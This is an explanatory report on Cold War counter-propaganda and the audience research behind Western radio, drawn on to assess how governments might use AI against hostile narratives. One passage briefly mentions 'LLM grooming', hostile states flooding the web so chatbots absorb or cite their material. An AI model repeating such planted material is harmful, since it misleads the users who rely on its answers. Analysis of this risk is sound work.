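# What Cold War Counter-Propaganda Evidence Implies for States Using AI Against Hostile Narratives

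## What did Cold War counter-propaganda consist of, and what does AI add?

Counter-propaganda means the messages that a government or its agents issue to weaken an adversary's propaganda, whether by answering it or by offering an alternative account. During the Cold War, Western governments relied mainly on radio broadcasts to the Soviet bloc in its own languages, public rebuttals of Soviet falsehoods, and secret funding of books, articles and news agencies. Generative AI, which produces text, sound or images, gives governments another tool for the same purpose.

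In the Soviet Union and the Eastern European states it controlled, the Communist Party held a near-monopoly on news. Abroad, Soviet agencies ran covert influence work they called active measures. *Soviet Subversion, Disinformation and Propaganda* (Cull, Gatov and colleagues, 2017), a history of the Western response, lists the main techniques: front organisations that posed as independent, agents of influence, stories planted in foreign newspapers, and forgeries such as a fake American embassy report about a plan to overthrow the government of Ghana. Much of this was disinformation, meaning false or misleading material spread deliberately. Western radio mostly countered the news monopoly, while official rebuttal countered active measures.

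### Open broadcasting

The Voice of America (VOA) is the American government's official foreign broadcaster. It went on air on 25 February 1942 with a promise to tell the truth, whether the news was good or bad. The federal government funded it openly, and the State Department ran it until 1953, when the new United States Information Agency (USIA) took over. Around the time of the Korean War, it grew from 25 languages to 45, many of them for listeners in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact* is the source for these details. It records a 2004 Stanford conference of former broadcasters and historians of the communist archives.

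VOA's charter called for accurate and objective news, but presidents pressured the station. During the Cuban missile crisis, a USIA officer sat in the newsroom and cleared every item about Cuba. The station's independence is still disputed. In November 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that officials had broken the law in firing its director, part of a wider effort to dismantle the broadcaster, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules*, 2026).

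The BBC's overseas service began in 1932, in English, for people abroad who thought of Britain as home. It added foreign languages in 1938 and Russian in 1946 (Bratersky, 2011). From the Second World War until April 2014, British taxpayers funded the service through a grant that the Foreign Office administered, while the BBC kept editorial control. *BBC World Service and the political economy of cultural value* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2014) shows how ambiguous that control was at the start. The minister who announced it to Parliament in 1946 added that it would be "unthinkable" for the BBC to broadcast, at public expense, doctrines "hopelessly at variance" with British foreign policy.

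Radio Free Europe (RFE) and Radio Liberty (RL) had a different job. RFE first broadcast on 4 July 1950, to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. RL followed on 1 March 1953, addressing the Soviet Union in Russian and 17 other languages. The two merged in 1976 into RFE/RL, which still operates. Congress supplied most of the money, secretly through the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) until 1971 and openly after that, as RFE/RL's *Our History* acknowledges. (Some histories give 1972, because the CIA's supervision outlasted its funding by nine months, according to a chronology in a University of Maryland digital archive.)

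The founders of these two stations wanted surrogate broadcasting, meaning foreign-funded radio that acts as the home news service a censored country lacks. VOA's broadcasts to Poland covered America and the world, whereas RFE's chiefly covered Poland. RL's staff listened to small local stations across the Soviet Union, picked out stories that the national media had ignored, and broadcast them to the whole country. Émigrés wrote and read the programmes and spoke of "our country". Each of RFE's five national services decided what to say within broad guidance from Washington, and managers usually checked political programmes after they had aired.

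Communist governments responded with arrests, their own counter-propaganda and, above all, jamming, which means transmitting noise on a station's frequency so that nobody can hear it. The Soviet Union eventually built about 3,000 jamming transmitters against about 150 Western transmitter stations. It eased its jamming of VOA and the BBC when relations with the West improved, but it jammed RFE/RL continuously until November 1988.

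### Official rebuttal

For decades the CIA tracked Soviet disinformation, but the White House chose not to confront it in public. The Reagan administration reversed that policy and set up the Active Measures Working Group, a committee of officials from the State Department, the CIA, the FBI and USIA. A Wilson Center account sums up the group's method as "Report-Analyze-Publicize". Before complaining in public, the group collected evidence that a story was false and that Soviet agencies were behind it. It then wrote reports for Congress and briefed the press, and USIA officers gave the material to journalists abroad.

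The audience was therefore mostly outside the Soviet bloc. Schoen and Lamb (2012), in *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*, credit the group with alerting both foreign and domestic audiences to "how they were being duped". The group meant to reach Americans too, which makes it a closer precedent for today's counter-disinformation offices than any of the radio stations.

### Covert publishing

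Britain started earlier and worked in secret. In 1948 the Foreign Office created the Information Research Department (IRD) to counter Soviet propaganda, and funded it through the Secret Vote, the part of the budget that Parliament approved without seeing the details. Its staff turned sanitised intelligence and research on Soviet life into articles and briefings for editors, politicians, trade unionists and friendly governments, mainly in the West and the developing world. The department grew from 227 people in 1960 to 362 in 1965 (Cormac, *Techniques of Covert Propaganda*) and closed in 1977. In January 1978, journalists at *The Observer* prepared to reveal that it had planted articles in newspapers across Africa and South America and secretly run publishing houses (Dublin Review of Books, 2026).

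The CIA's largest publishing operation addressed readers inside the Soviet bloc. From July 1956 to September 1991 it bought, printed or supplied Western and dissident books and sent them east by post, through book fairs and churches, and in the luggage of travellers, sailors and lorry drivers. According to a review by the CIA's chief historian, the total was as many as 10 million volumes (CIA, 2025). The programme's managers wanted slow, peaceful change and took care not to set off uprisings.

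Practitioners classify this work by how openly the sponsor appears. White propaganda states its true source. VOA is the standard example, and American Foreign Relations' *Propaganda* uses it. Grey propaganda leaves the source unclear. RFE was grey until 1971 because its parent committee presented itself as a private corporation of "freedom-loving American citizens" while the CIA passed it public money, as a Hoover Institution history explains. Black propaganda names a false source. In 1956 British officials produced a pamphlet that looked like an Egyptian government leaflet and proposed supplying oil to Egypt's friends and denying it to Egypt's enemies. It circulated among American oil companies, and the US government recognised it as black propaganda but did not work out who had produced it.

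The colours classify propaganda by its source, regardless of whether the message is true. Some scholars include lying in their definition of black propaganda, but British officials did not in a 1960 brief that Cormac published. They thought a black pamphlet should expose some fact that communists wished to hide, and they cared most about whether anyone could trace it. Because direction-finding equipment can locate a transmitter, they classed most black radio as merely "disavowable". In the United States, an Operations Coordinating Board paper from the 1950s limited the State Department and USIA to activities that the government could acknowledge if it had to.

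### What a language model can do for a government

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Engineers train it to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers after each prediction to make the right answer more likely. After enough training, it can continue almost any text fluently and with a good deal of accurate knowledge. Further training on examples and human ratings turns it into a chatbot that follows instructions. Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on the pages they retrieve. The training rewards likely and well-rated text, so a fluent answer may still be wrong.

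Monitoring is one of four jobs for which governments use or plan to use LLMs. During the Cold War, the BBC's monitoring section had 60 to 70 people following Soviet radio, television and news agencies every day, while Radio Moscow alone broadcast in about 80 languages. An LLM can read posts and articles in most of those languages, summarise them, and group the ones that repeat the same story. But it cannot settle which stories count as hostile, and if posts are grouped carelessly, a citizen's honest complaint may be labelled foreign propaganda.

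AI also speeds up translation and drafting. VOA and RFE needed a staff of native speakers for each language. With an LLM, one official can produce a counter-narrative (a message that weakens a particular hostile story by correcting or reframing it) in dozens of languages within minutes, with a version for each audience. This cuts the cost of writing, though RFE's managers would probably have objected that writing was never the scarce part. They prized émigrés who knew their listeners' politics and jokes.

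An LLM can also hold conversations, which had little precedent in the Cold War. Radio stations broadcast one way. They learned about their listeners from letters and from interviews with more than 150,000 travellers to the West, and slowly changed their programmes in response. The closest equivalent to a conversation was the work of USIA officers who cultivated local editors one at a time. A chatbot can respond to each person's objections at any hour, and can do this for very large numbers of people at once.

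The last job is to supply the answers people get from chatbots. A government can run its own chatbot or publish accurate material for commercial chatbots to find and cite. The second approach resembles the IRD's practice of giving research to editors who printed it under their own names, and in both cases readers may not be able to tell where the material came from. Hostile states can also publish large amounts of material online so that chatbots absorb or cite it, a practice known as LLM grooming.

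So AI adds speed and volume, and it adds two-way talk. It does not by itself give a government an audience.

### Closed and open audiences

The largest difference between the two periods is how much information audiences can get. In the Hoover Institution's conference record, A. Ross Johnson and R. Eugene Parta, two veterans of RFE/RL, listed nine reasons for the success of Western radio. One was that Soviet and East European listeners lived in an "information-poor" environment. They had propaganda and censorship at home and few other ways to learn what was happening, so a foreign station that carried real news met a need they already felt. Gregory Mitrovich, the historian who summarised the conference, questioned what need a government's broadcast fills where people have the internet, satellite television and mobile phones.

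Most AI-driven defence works in that second kind of place, an open society with more news than anyone can read, and its audience is often the government's own public. Cull and colleagues, writing before the spread of chatbots, named two further complications. Many readers now pick the news that confirms what they already think. Exposing lies also hurts the present Russian government less than it hurt the Soviet Union, because the Soviet Union claimed to be truthful and the present government makes little effort to appear so.

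The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Cold War governments also spoke to open societies, including their own. Risso (2013) points out in *Radio Wars* that they used radio to persuade Western listeners to accept higher defence spending, and the British brief of 1960 mentions a panel of letter writers among the IRD's contacts in Britain. Some societies are still closed today. Russian authorities forced RFE/RL to suspend its Moscow operations in 2022 and labelled it an "undesirable organization" in 2024. A state that wants to reach Russians now faces a problem similar to the Cold War one, with websites blocked instead of radio frequencies jammed.

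### What the evidence has to answer

A source is credible to the extent that its audience believes it is informed and honest. Listeners in the Soviet bloc often tuned to the BBC to check what RFE had told them, which suggests that they did not find the two stations equally credible. Can a government earn credibility when software writes its words, and does it matter whether the audience knows?

Reach is the size of the audience that receives a message. Broadcasters usually express it as weekly reach, the share of a population that uses a station or channel at least once a week. VOA's was nearly 15 per cent of Soviet adults for most of the 1980s. AI makes messages cheap to produce, but does it get them to people who have met the hostile story, or only add to the messages those people ignore?

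Backfire is a result opposite to the one intended, in beliefs, behaviour or trust in the sender. From 1950, official guidance was that broadcasts to Eastern Europe "should not promise imminent liberation or encourage active revolt". Declassified files in the Wilson Center's *Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty* show that after the Hungarian uprising of 1956, in which thousands died, American officials had to review whether Radio Free Europe's Hungarian programmes had followed that guidance. Radio Free Europe had human editors who knew the country they were speaking to. The question for governments is whether the risk of backfire rises or falls when they hand part of that work to an AI system that converses with thousands of people at once.

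## How many people listened to Western radio, and how do we know?

In an average week between 1978 and 1990, about a quarter of Soviet adults heard at least one Western station. The estimate comes from Parta (2007), who for many years directed Soviet Area Audience and Opinion Research (SAAOR), Radio Liberty's listener research unit. The unit could not survey people inside the Soviet Union, because the authorities would have regarded that as close to espionage. So it questioned Soviet citizens who were briefly abroad and used a computer model to estimate listening among people who had stayed at home.

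### Interviewing travellers

Radio Liberty's researchers made their first large attempt to study the station's audience at the 1958 Brussels World Fair, where they contacted more than 300 Soviet citizens and found 65 listeners. Interviewing continued through the 1960s, but too haphazardly to support an estimate of the audience. It became more systematic after 1970, when détente brought more Soviet travellers to the West. According to Parta's *SAAOR Survey Methodology* (2007), the station's research unit gave the work to independent research institutes and wrote a standard questionnaire, but at first interviewers could not use it openly. Soviet travellers usually moved in supervised groups, and many groups had apparently been briefed on how to deal with foreigners. Interviewers therefore held a general conversation about the media and filled in the questionnaire as soon as it ended. They did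 not know that any one station had a special interest in the answers.

By the mid-1980s travellers were less wary, and interviewers could bring out the questionnaire during the meeting. The number of interviews rose to over 5,000 a year by the end of the decade, and the unit's total for 1972 to 1990 passed 50,000.

The institutes made random checks that the interviews had taken place. From the late 1970s the unit also compared results from different cities using chi-square tests, which show whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, and left out data that did not fit. These comparisons guard against a careless interviewer in one city but cannot detect an error that every city shares.

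A separate project questioned emigrants, mostly Jewish, with some ethnic Germans. Parta gives their number as over 25,000 in his 2007 book and over 15,000 in his later memoir. Emigrants would answer a detailed questionnaire directly, but leaving the Soviet Union was a political act and they listened at twice the travellers' rate, so the unit used their answers as a cross-check rather than to estimate the size of the audience. In 1990 Radio Liberty came first among both travellers and emigrants, with 65 per cent of Western-radio listeners in one group and 61 per cent in the other. VOA, the BBC and the German station Deutsche Welle followed in the same order in both groups.

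### From travellers to a whole population

Soviet travellers were more often male, urban, educated and middle-aged than the population at large, and about a quarter belonged to the Communist Party, compared with 9 per cent of adults. A plain average of their answers would therefore mislead. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, working on a contract from USIA, developed a method to correct for this. *The MIT Mass Media Computer Simulation Methodology* (Parta, 2007) outlines the method, which mainly involves splitting the population into groups, finding the listening rate in each, and weighting each group by its real size.

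Take an invented country of 100 million adults, where researchers have interviewed 1,000 travellers.

| Group | Share of all adults | Travellers interviewed | Listeners among them | Listening rate | Points added to the national estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, secondary education or more | 25% | 700 | 280 | 40% | 10 |
| Town, less education | 30% | 150 | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Village, secondary education or more | 15% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 3 |
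| Village, less education | 30% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 3 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% | 22 |

A third of the travellers interviewed listened to Western radio, but the national estimate is 22 per cent. The estimate is lower because the group most likely to listen made up 70 per cent of the interviews but only a quarter of the country's population.

The MIT model had 480 groups instead of four. Three age bands, two levels of education, two sexes and town or country give 24 combinations. Ten regions raise that to 240, and Party membership doubles it. The Soviet census did not publish a table that crossed all these traits, and even several thousand interviews left many groups almost empty. The team dealt with both gaps using an algorithm from the Harvard statistician Frederick Mosteller, which estimates the cells of a table from its totals. If a census gives the number of townspeople and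 the number of people with secondary education, but not the number who are both, the algorithm adjusts a provisional table, rows and columns in turn, until it matches every published total. The team then applied the same method to listening rates. In the 1980s the unit dropped Party membership from the model after finding that it did not predict listening.

The researchers tested how far they could trust the results for each group by asking how much the estimate would change if they had misclassified one person. In the invented country, one extra listener adds 600,000 people to the national audience if that person is among the 50 less-educated villagers, but only about 36,000 if among the 700 educated townspeople. The real survey was weakest on old, uneducated women in the countryside and strongest on educated, middle-aged men in towns, who did much of the listening. From 1986 the unit also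 reported separately on its "core audience" of urban adults with secondary education, who made up about 47 million of the 210 million adults and listened at about double the national rate.

Reweighting assumes that the travellers in each group resemble the people in that group who stayed at home. Suppose that in the example 40 per cent of educated townspeople with exit permits listen, but only 30 per cent of those without permits do. The true national figure is then 19.5 per cent, but reweighting still gives 22. The Soviet authorities screened travellers for loyalty, and Parta concedes in *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (2007) that there was no real way to correct for this. The direction of the error is hard to guess. Loyal citizens may have listened less, or admitted to less, which would make the estimate too low, but travellers were also more interested in politics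 than most people, which would make it too high.

### The audience, station by station

The first projections, from about 2,000 interviews in 1970–72, gave VOA a weekly reach of 23 per cent, Radio Liberty 11 per cent and the BBC 5 per cent. Parta (2007), in *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*, treats these as rough approximations and has more confidence in the figures from the late 1970s on. In the 1980s the BBC reached between 5 and 10 per cent of adults a week, and VOA reached about 15 per cent. Deutsche Welle stayed near 5 per cent until 1986, then fell to about 2 per cent. Radio Liberty, which was constantly jammed, rose from about 7 per cent in 1980 to about 10 per cent in 1985. By 1989 Western radio as a whole had about 25 million listeners on an average day and over 50 million in a week. The totals are smaller than the sum of the stations' audiences because many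 people listened to more than one station.

The one-quarter figure is an average, and listening varied sharply around it. Listening peaked in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It fell from 25.6 per cent in 1985 to 18.9 per cent in 1986, when glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, made the Soviet press livelier and so a stronger competitor to foreign stations. It recovered as jamming ended in 1987 and 1988.

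Jamming reduced listening time more than it reduced the number of listeners. After the Soviet Union resumed jamming VOA, the BBC and Deutsche Welle in August 1980, 51 per cent of listeners in one SAAOR study said that they tuned in less often, and they also listened for shorter periods. Weekly reach was back at its 1980 level by 1984, but each listener was hearing less. The same effect appears in the daily figures. In 1980, while Radio Liberty was still the only jammed station, Western radio reached about 8 per cent of adults on an average day and 25 per cent in a week, so the average listener tuned in on about 2.2 days a week (seven times 8, divided by 25). In 1989, with no jamming, daily reach was about 12 per cent and weekly reach was again about 25 per cent, or about 3.4 days a week. The excitement of the period probably explains some of the increase.

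After the Soviet Union stopped jamming Radio Liberty in November 1988, the station's weekly reach rose from 10 per cent to 16.8 per cent, or about 35 million people, in the second half of 1989. This made it the most popular Western station. The rise was steepest in Moscow and Leningrad, where jamming had been heaviest, which suggests that the end of jamming caused it, although the rise was also steep in the Baltic republics, where nationalism was running high. Most of the new listeners came from other Western stations and the total audience grew only slightly, so at that stage jamming had mainly affected which foreign station people heard.

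Other figures are higher than 25 per cent, but they mostly cover different people and different periods. Parta's memoir, *Under the Radar* (2022), puts the audience for Western radio at about a third of urban Soviet adults, and his earlier book reports that 30–40 per cent of adults had listened at some time during the Cold War.

| Population | Period | Share who listened |
|---|---|---|
| All Soviet adults, 1980 | An average day | About 8% |
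| All Soviet adults, 1980 | An average week | About 25% |
| All Soviet adults, 1980 | An average month | Just over 30% |
| All Soviet adults, 1980 | The whole year | 34% |
| Urban Soviet adults | After the 1950s, frequency not stated | About a third |
| Russian adults, in polls of the 1990s | Ever, for a particular station | About 30–40% |

The 30–40 per cent in the last row is hard to reconcile with the annual figure. If a third of adults heard Western radio in a single year, the share who had heard it at some point in forty years must have been larger. The discrepancy is partly because the Russian pollsters asked about each station separately, and the share who had ever heard any station would be higher than the share for one. Some Russian surveys in the early 1990s suggested that up to half of all adults had listened at some point, which fits the annual figure better.

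To measure its audience in Eastern Europe, Radio Free Europe's research unit interviewed about 100,000 travellers between the early 1960s and 1989. RFE/RL's *Radio Free Europe's Audience Reach Behind the Iron Curtain* presents the resulting weekly series for Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania from 1963. Audiences there were generally larger than in the Soviet Union. According to a paper by Lechoslaw Gawlikowski in the Hoover Institution conference record, 40 to 50 per cent of Polish adults listened regularly to Radio Free Europe in most years, rising to 80 per cent during the workers' unrest of 1970 and nearly 70 per cent after the government declared martial law in 1981. In Czechoslovakia, nearly a third of the population listened to Western stations, and VOA was the most popular because the regime jammed Radio Free Europe very effectively. Jordan Baev, who studied Bulgaria,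 thought there was no objective database from which to judge Radio Free Europe's effect there.

### Who listened, and who heard it second-hand

The typical listener in the traveller surveys was a man of 30 to 50 with at least secondary education who lived in a town. Listening was highest in Moscow, Leningrad, the Baltic republics and the Caucasus, and lowest in Central Asia, Moldavia and provincial Russia. In 1989 Radio Liberty reached 28 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women each week, according to the charts in Parta (2007), *Who Were the Listeners and What Did They Hear?*.

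Party members were as likely to listen as anyone else. They needed accurate information for their work, and some said they wanted to know the adversary. Political outlook made much more difference. SAAOR used over 3,000 interviews to sort urban citizens by their views on civil liberties, and classed about one in eight as "liberal". Almost 80 per cent of these liberals listened to Western radio, and they made up half of Radio Liberty's audience. People in the middle of the scale preferred VOA, the BBC and Deutsche Welle, while hardliners relied on Soviet television. So Radio Liberty, the most political station, mostly reached people who already disagreed with the government.

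News also travelled beyond the people who owned a good radio and were willing to listen through the noise. In a study of 4,496 urban travellers from the late 1970s, which Parta describes in *Western Radio's Place in the USSR Media Environment* (2007), 35 per cent named Western radio as a source of international news and 26 per cent as a source of national news. Listeners were also much more likely than non-listeners to get news by word of mouth. Party members listened at the normal rate but used word of mouth about half as much as other people and seldom discussed what they had heard.

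Parta concludes that conversation carried Western news to a far larger part of Soviet society than listened to the broadcasts. That is plausible, but the correlation only shows that listeners lived among people who talked about the news, and does not measure how many others heard a given report. *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR* (Parta, 2007) quotes the nearest thing to a measurement, which comes from Maury Lisann, an American researcher who pieced together Soviet findings in 1975. Lisann put the foreign-radio audience at 40 to 60 million people and estimated that major stories known mainly through foreign radio reached 50 to 75 per cent of various population groups.

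### The regimes' own polls

Communist governments also wanted to know who was listening, and their sociologists could interview people at home. Around 1980 the Institute of Sociology of the Soviet Academy of Sciences surveyed 6,365 people in six large cities and kept the results from the public. Elena Bashkirova, who had worked there, presented them in 2004. *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives* (Parta, 2007) compares them with Radio Liberty's traveller surveys. The Soviet survey found that 27 per cent listened every week, while the traveller surveys gave between 20 and 26 per cent for 1979 to 1981. Parta calls the two very close.

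The two figures are less close than they look, because the Soviet one covers only cities, while Radio Liberty's covers the whole country, including villages, where people listened much less. Radio Liberty's urban estimate alone must have been well above 25 per cent. So the Soviet sociologists found fewer weekly listeners in urban areas than Radio Liberty did, though people may well have hidden their listening from an official interviewer.

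The surveys of city dwellers found a different audience from the traveller surveys. In total, 62 per cent listened, including 35 per cent who listened less than once a week. Men and women listened equally, and people aged 16 to 24 made up 44 per cent of the audience. Among listeners, 69 per cent gave music and entertainment as a reason for listening, compared with about 20 per cent of travellers. Parta argues that few young people got permission to go abroad, and that those who did were unusually interested in politics. That is probably right, and it means that the traveller surveys' picture of the typical listener as a serious middle-aged man partly reflects who could travel.

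In Poland the regime's polling centre, OBOP, secretly reported to Party leaders that Radio Free Europe's audience had grown from about 20 per cent of adults in 1976 to 31 per cent in 1979 and 53 per cent in 1981. Under martial law OBOP's figures fell to 16 per cent in 1983 and 13 per cent in 1985, and it "recalculated" its 1980 figure from 48 per cent to 15. Researchers at the army's political academy, however, found that 67 per cent of conscripts listened in 1981 and 51 per cent in 1983. Gawlikowski concluded that OBOP had deliberately lowered its numbers to please the Party. OBOP's earlier results had been 10 to 20 per cent below Radio Free Europe's, except in 1980 and 1981, when the two roughly agreed and, in Gawlikowski's view, OBOP was free of political interference.

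From 1988 Western news organisations could put questions into Soviet polls. *Data Validation* (Parta, 2007) compares the results with travellers' answers. In a poll of Muscovites for CBS and the *New York Times*, 25 per cent thought that Soviet policy in Afghanistan had completely succeeded, against 27 per cent of travellers. Support for Gorbachev was 79 per cent in a poll for *Time* and 78 per cent among travellers. These matches suggest that by then travellers held fairly ordinary opinions, but they are weak evidence about travellers in the 1970s, when the authorities were choosier about whom they let travel.

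The first direct comparisons of listening date from 1990. The traveller survey put the annual audience for all Western radio at 29 per cent, close to the 30 and 33 per cent found by two Soviet institutes. For Radio Liberty alone, however, the traveller survey gave 19.1 per cent and the Soviet polls 13 and 14.2 per cent. Local pollsters in the Baltic republics put the weekly reach of RFE/RL at 14 per cent, while Radio Liberty's researchers had estimated 18.6 per cent the year before. In Leningrad the local figure was 20 per cent and Radio Liberty's was 24, from surveys two years apart. The figures for students in Vilnius nearly matched, at 28 and 29 per cent. Respondents may have been reluctant to name the station that Soviet media had attacked most, as SAAOR suspected. Even so, the figure for Western radio as a whole is better supported than Radio Liberty's share of it.

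### Who produced the figures, and why it matters

Radio Liberty had an interest in large audience figures. Parta writes in his memoir that the station survived several attacks from American officials and members of Congress because SAAOR could demonstrate a sizeable audience, and that other broadcasters used the same data to defend their budgets. He directed the unit and wrote both the main account of its methods and most of the comparisons that support them. In *To Monitor and be Monitored*, Johnson (2017), also a veteran of the stations, judges the surveys "second-best" but reasonably accurate. This does not prove that anyone inflated the figures. The unit used outside institutes, shared its data with rival stations, and recorded a slump in 1986 that could not have helped its case. But Parta himself says that the surveys' agreement with other polls is not scientific proof.

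The surveys for Eastern Europe are harder to judge. East Europeans travelled more freely than Soviet citizens and spoke to interviewers more readily, so in that respect the samples were better. But Johnson notes that there is no guide to Radio Free Europe's methods comparable to the one for Radio Liberty. Ioana Macrea-Toma, a researcher at the Blinken OSA Archivum in Budapest, which holds much of the material, has examined the surveys most critically, comparing them with the station's corporate records and declassified communist archives.

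Radio Free Europe concluded in 1989 that 53 per cent of adults in Eastern Europe listened to its programmes, and *More than "Soul Catchers"* (Macrea-Toma, 2024) starts from that figure. According to the Blinken OSA Archivum's summary of Ioana Macrea-Toma's article in the *Journal of Cold War Studies* (2024), analysts interviewed refugees and travellers in informal and often precarious settings and combined the fragments into results that often clashed with local realities. The analysts also had trouble reconciling Western ideas of civil liberties with the social and economic equality that many East Europeans valued. Macrea-Toma places the work somewhere between social research and intelligence gathering. She argues for a middle way between treating the surveys as propaganda and treating them as neutral data.

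Her criticism weakens the headline figure more than the trends. A bias that stays roughly constant from year to year distorts estimates of audience size but still lets us see when listening rose or fell, so the surges in Poland in 1970 and 1981 are more trustworthy than any single percentage. Historians in the region have nonetheless used findings like the 53 per cent to argue that Western ideas of freedom helped to bring down the communist regimes. To support that argument, they would also need evidence of how listening affected people.

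## Did listening change what people believed or did?

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 near Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigational error. For almost a week Soviet media made only cryptic references to a foreign plane that had violated the border, while Western stations reported the event in detail. On 7 September Soviet media admitted that the country's air defences had destroyed the plane. They then tried to persuade the public that the flight had been an American provocation, meant to probe Soviet defences and perhaps to start a war.

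Radio Liberty's research unit, SAAOR, sent its interviewers questions about the incident straight away, and in two months they collected 274 answers from Soviet travellers. Of the travellers who did not listen to Western radio, 80 per cent accepted the Soviet version of events, compared with 18 per cent of those who did. Parta adds that over half of the listeners believed the Western version and another 30 per cent did not know which to believe.

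Chance cannot explain a 62-point gap, even in a sample this small. But other events from the same decade had weaker effects, or effects that are harder to measure.

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, VOA told listeners in Ukraine, Russia and Eastern Europe how dangerous the radiation was and how to protect themselves. Such advice could change what people did that same day. The Hoover Institution's conference record counts the broadcasts among VOA's greatest triumphs and says they helped inspire praise from US Secretary of State George Shultz. It also lists Chernobyl among the crises that drew more listeners to Western radio, although 1986 as a whole was a poor year for the stations. Shultz's government paid for the broadcasts, and his praise is not evidence of how many listeners took the precautions.

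Western radio had much less success in shaping Soviet opinion of Solidarity, the independent Polish trade union. During the crisis of 1980 and 1981, Soviet media turned much of the Soviet public against the union. Parta argues that Western stations struggled whenever their audience felt directly threatened. The jamming that resumed in August 1980 is another possible cause, but it was still going on in 1983, when listeners and non-listeners disagreed sharply about the airliner.

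A survey on nuclear war supports the idea that fear made listeners harder to influence. Between July 1982 and December 1983, interviewers asked 2,983 Soviet travellers whether the danger of nuclear war had grown. Overall, 56 per cent thought it had, and the share rose from 47 per cent in the summer of 1982 to 65 per cent by late 1983. Asked why, 43 per cent blamed aggressive Western policy and 17 per cent the arms race. Parta found roughly the same proportions among listeners and non-listeners.

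The airliner question also differed from the other two because it concerned a single event that Soviet media had hidden for a week, so Western stations had facts that nobody else was supplying. The other two questions, whether Solidarity was a menace and who was to blame for the arms race, were matters of judgement that Soviet media discussed at length.

### The selection problem

People chose whether to listen, and those who already distrusted the Soviet government were more likely to do so. This seriously weakens the comparison between listeners and non-listeners, because some of the gap between them would have existed even if the stations had never mentioned the airliner.

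An invented example shows how large such a gap can be. Suppose sceptics make up 60 per cent of listeners but only 15 per cent of non-listeners. Suppose also that, whether or not they listen, 10 per cent of sceptics and 75 per cent of everyone else accept the official version of some event.

| | Out of 100 listeners | Out of 100 non-listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 60 | 15 |
| Sceptics who accept the official version | 6 | 1.5 |
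| Other people | 40 | 85 |
| Other people who accept the official version | 30 | 63.75 |
| Total who accept the official version | 36 | 65.25 |

In this example, listeners are about 29 percentage points less likely than non-listeners to accept the official version, but the broadcasts have not changed anyone's mind. The gap comes entirely from who chose to listen.

SAAOR's figures allow a rough check on how much of the real gap could have arisen this way. SAAOR classified 13 per cent of urban adults as liberals and 29 per cent as moderates. Among liberals, 79 per cent listened to foreign radio, and they made up a third of its audience. Among moderates, 40 per cent listened. So out of every 100 urban adults, about 10 were liberal listeners and about 12 were moderate listeners. If 10 liberals were a third of the audience, the whole audience was about 31. Liberals and moderates together therefore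 made up about 71 per cent of listeners (22 out of 31) and about 29 per cent of non-listeners (20 out of 69).

In the most extreme case, where every liberal and moderate rejected the Soviet story about the airliner and everyone else believed it, the story would have convinced 29 per cent of listeners and 71 per cent of non-listeners, a gap of 42 points. The actual gap was 62 points. Hearing the news may account for the other 20, but this is far from proof. The two surveys covered different people in different years, and the calculation treats everyone in a political group as alike, although moderates who listened were probably more sceptical than moderates who did not. The calculation could also understate the stations' influence, since years of listening may have helped make some people liberal, and it would count that effect as selection.

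Parta accepts that high correlations are "not proof of causality" and that, before glasnost, Western radio may have done little more than reinforce the views of the liberals, who were already highly critical of the system. He thinks it had more effect on the moderates, who might never have begun to think critically without the alternative information it gave them. In his view, change became possible when the moderates found common ground with the liberals in the late 1980s. His surveys cannot test the claim about the moderates, because they don't show what the moderates would have thought without the radio.

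### Television where the signal did not reach

Testing such a claim requires people who missed the broadcasts for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Most East Germans could watch West German television with an ordinary aerial, and 85 to 90 per cent regularly did, but hills and distance cut off most of the Dresden district in the south-east. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this difference in reception as a natural experiment, meaning a situation in which something outside people's control divides them almost as randomly as a researcher would.

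The data came from formerly secret surveys by an East German state body, the Central Institute for Youth Research. Between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell, the institute questioned 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly students, apprentices and young workers, with an average age of 23. Researchers handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups and collected them in a sealed urn to show people that their answers were anonymous. In the Dresden district, 64 per cent said they never watched West German television. In the other seven districts, only 2 per cent said they never watched it, and 65 per cent said they watched every day.

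A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers showed almost no difference in support for the regime. Viewers were slightly less supportive, but by so little that chance could explain it. This comparison suffers from the same selection problem as the radio surveys, so Kern and Hainmueller compared districts instead. Suppose that support for the regime is 0.13 points higher in districts with a signal, and that 62 per cent of people would watch if they had a signal but not otherwise. The signal makes no difference to the viewing of the other 38 per cent. The whole 0.13 points must therefore come from the 62 per cent, and their support must have risen by 0.13 divided by 0.62, or about 0.21 points. Statisticians call this the instrumental variable method. (The 62 per cent is the study's own estimate and the 0.13 is invented.)

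The method works only if the Dresden district was like the others except for its television reception. Dresden was typical on two dozen measures, including housing, education, crime and pollution, and its votes in the last reasonably free elections, in 1946, were also close to average. Few people could have moved to get better reception, because East Germans moved across a county border only once every 64 years on average.

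Watching West German television increased agreement with three statements, about Marxism-Leninism, attachment to East Germany and the way the state used its power. This contradicted the usual view that Western media undermined communist rule. Agreement rose by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or 6 to 9 per cent of the distance from full disagreement to full agreement. Kern and Hainmueller express this as an 11 to 15 per cent rise in average support.

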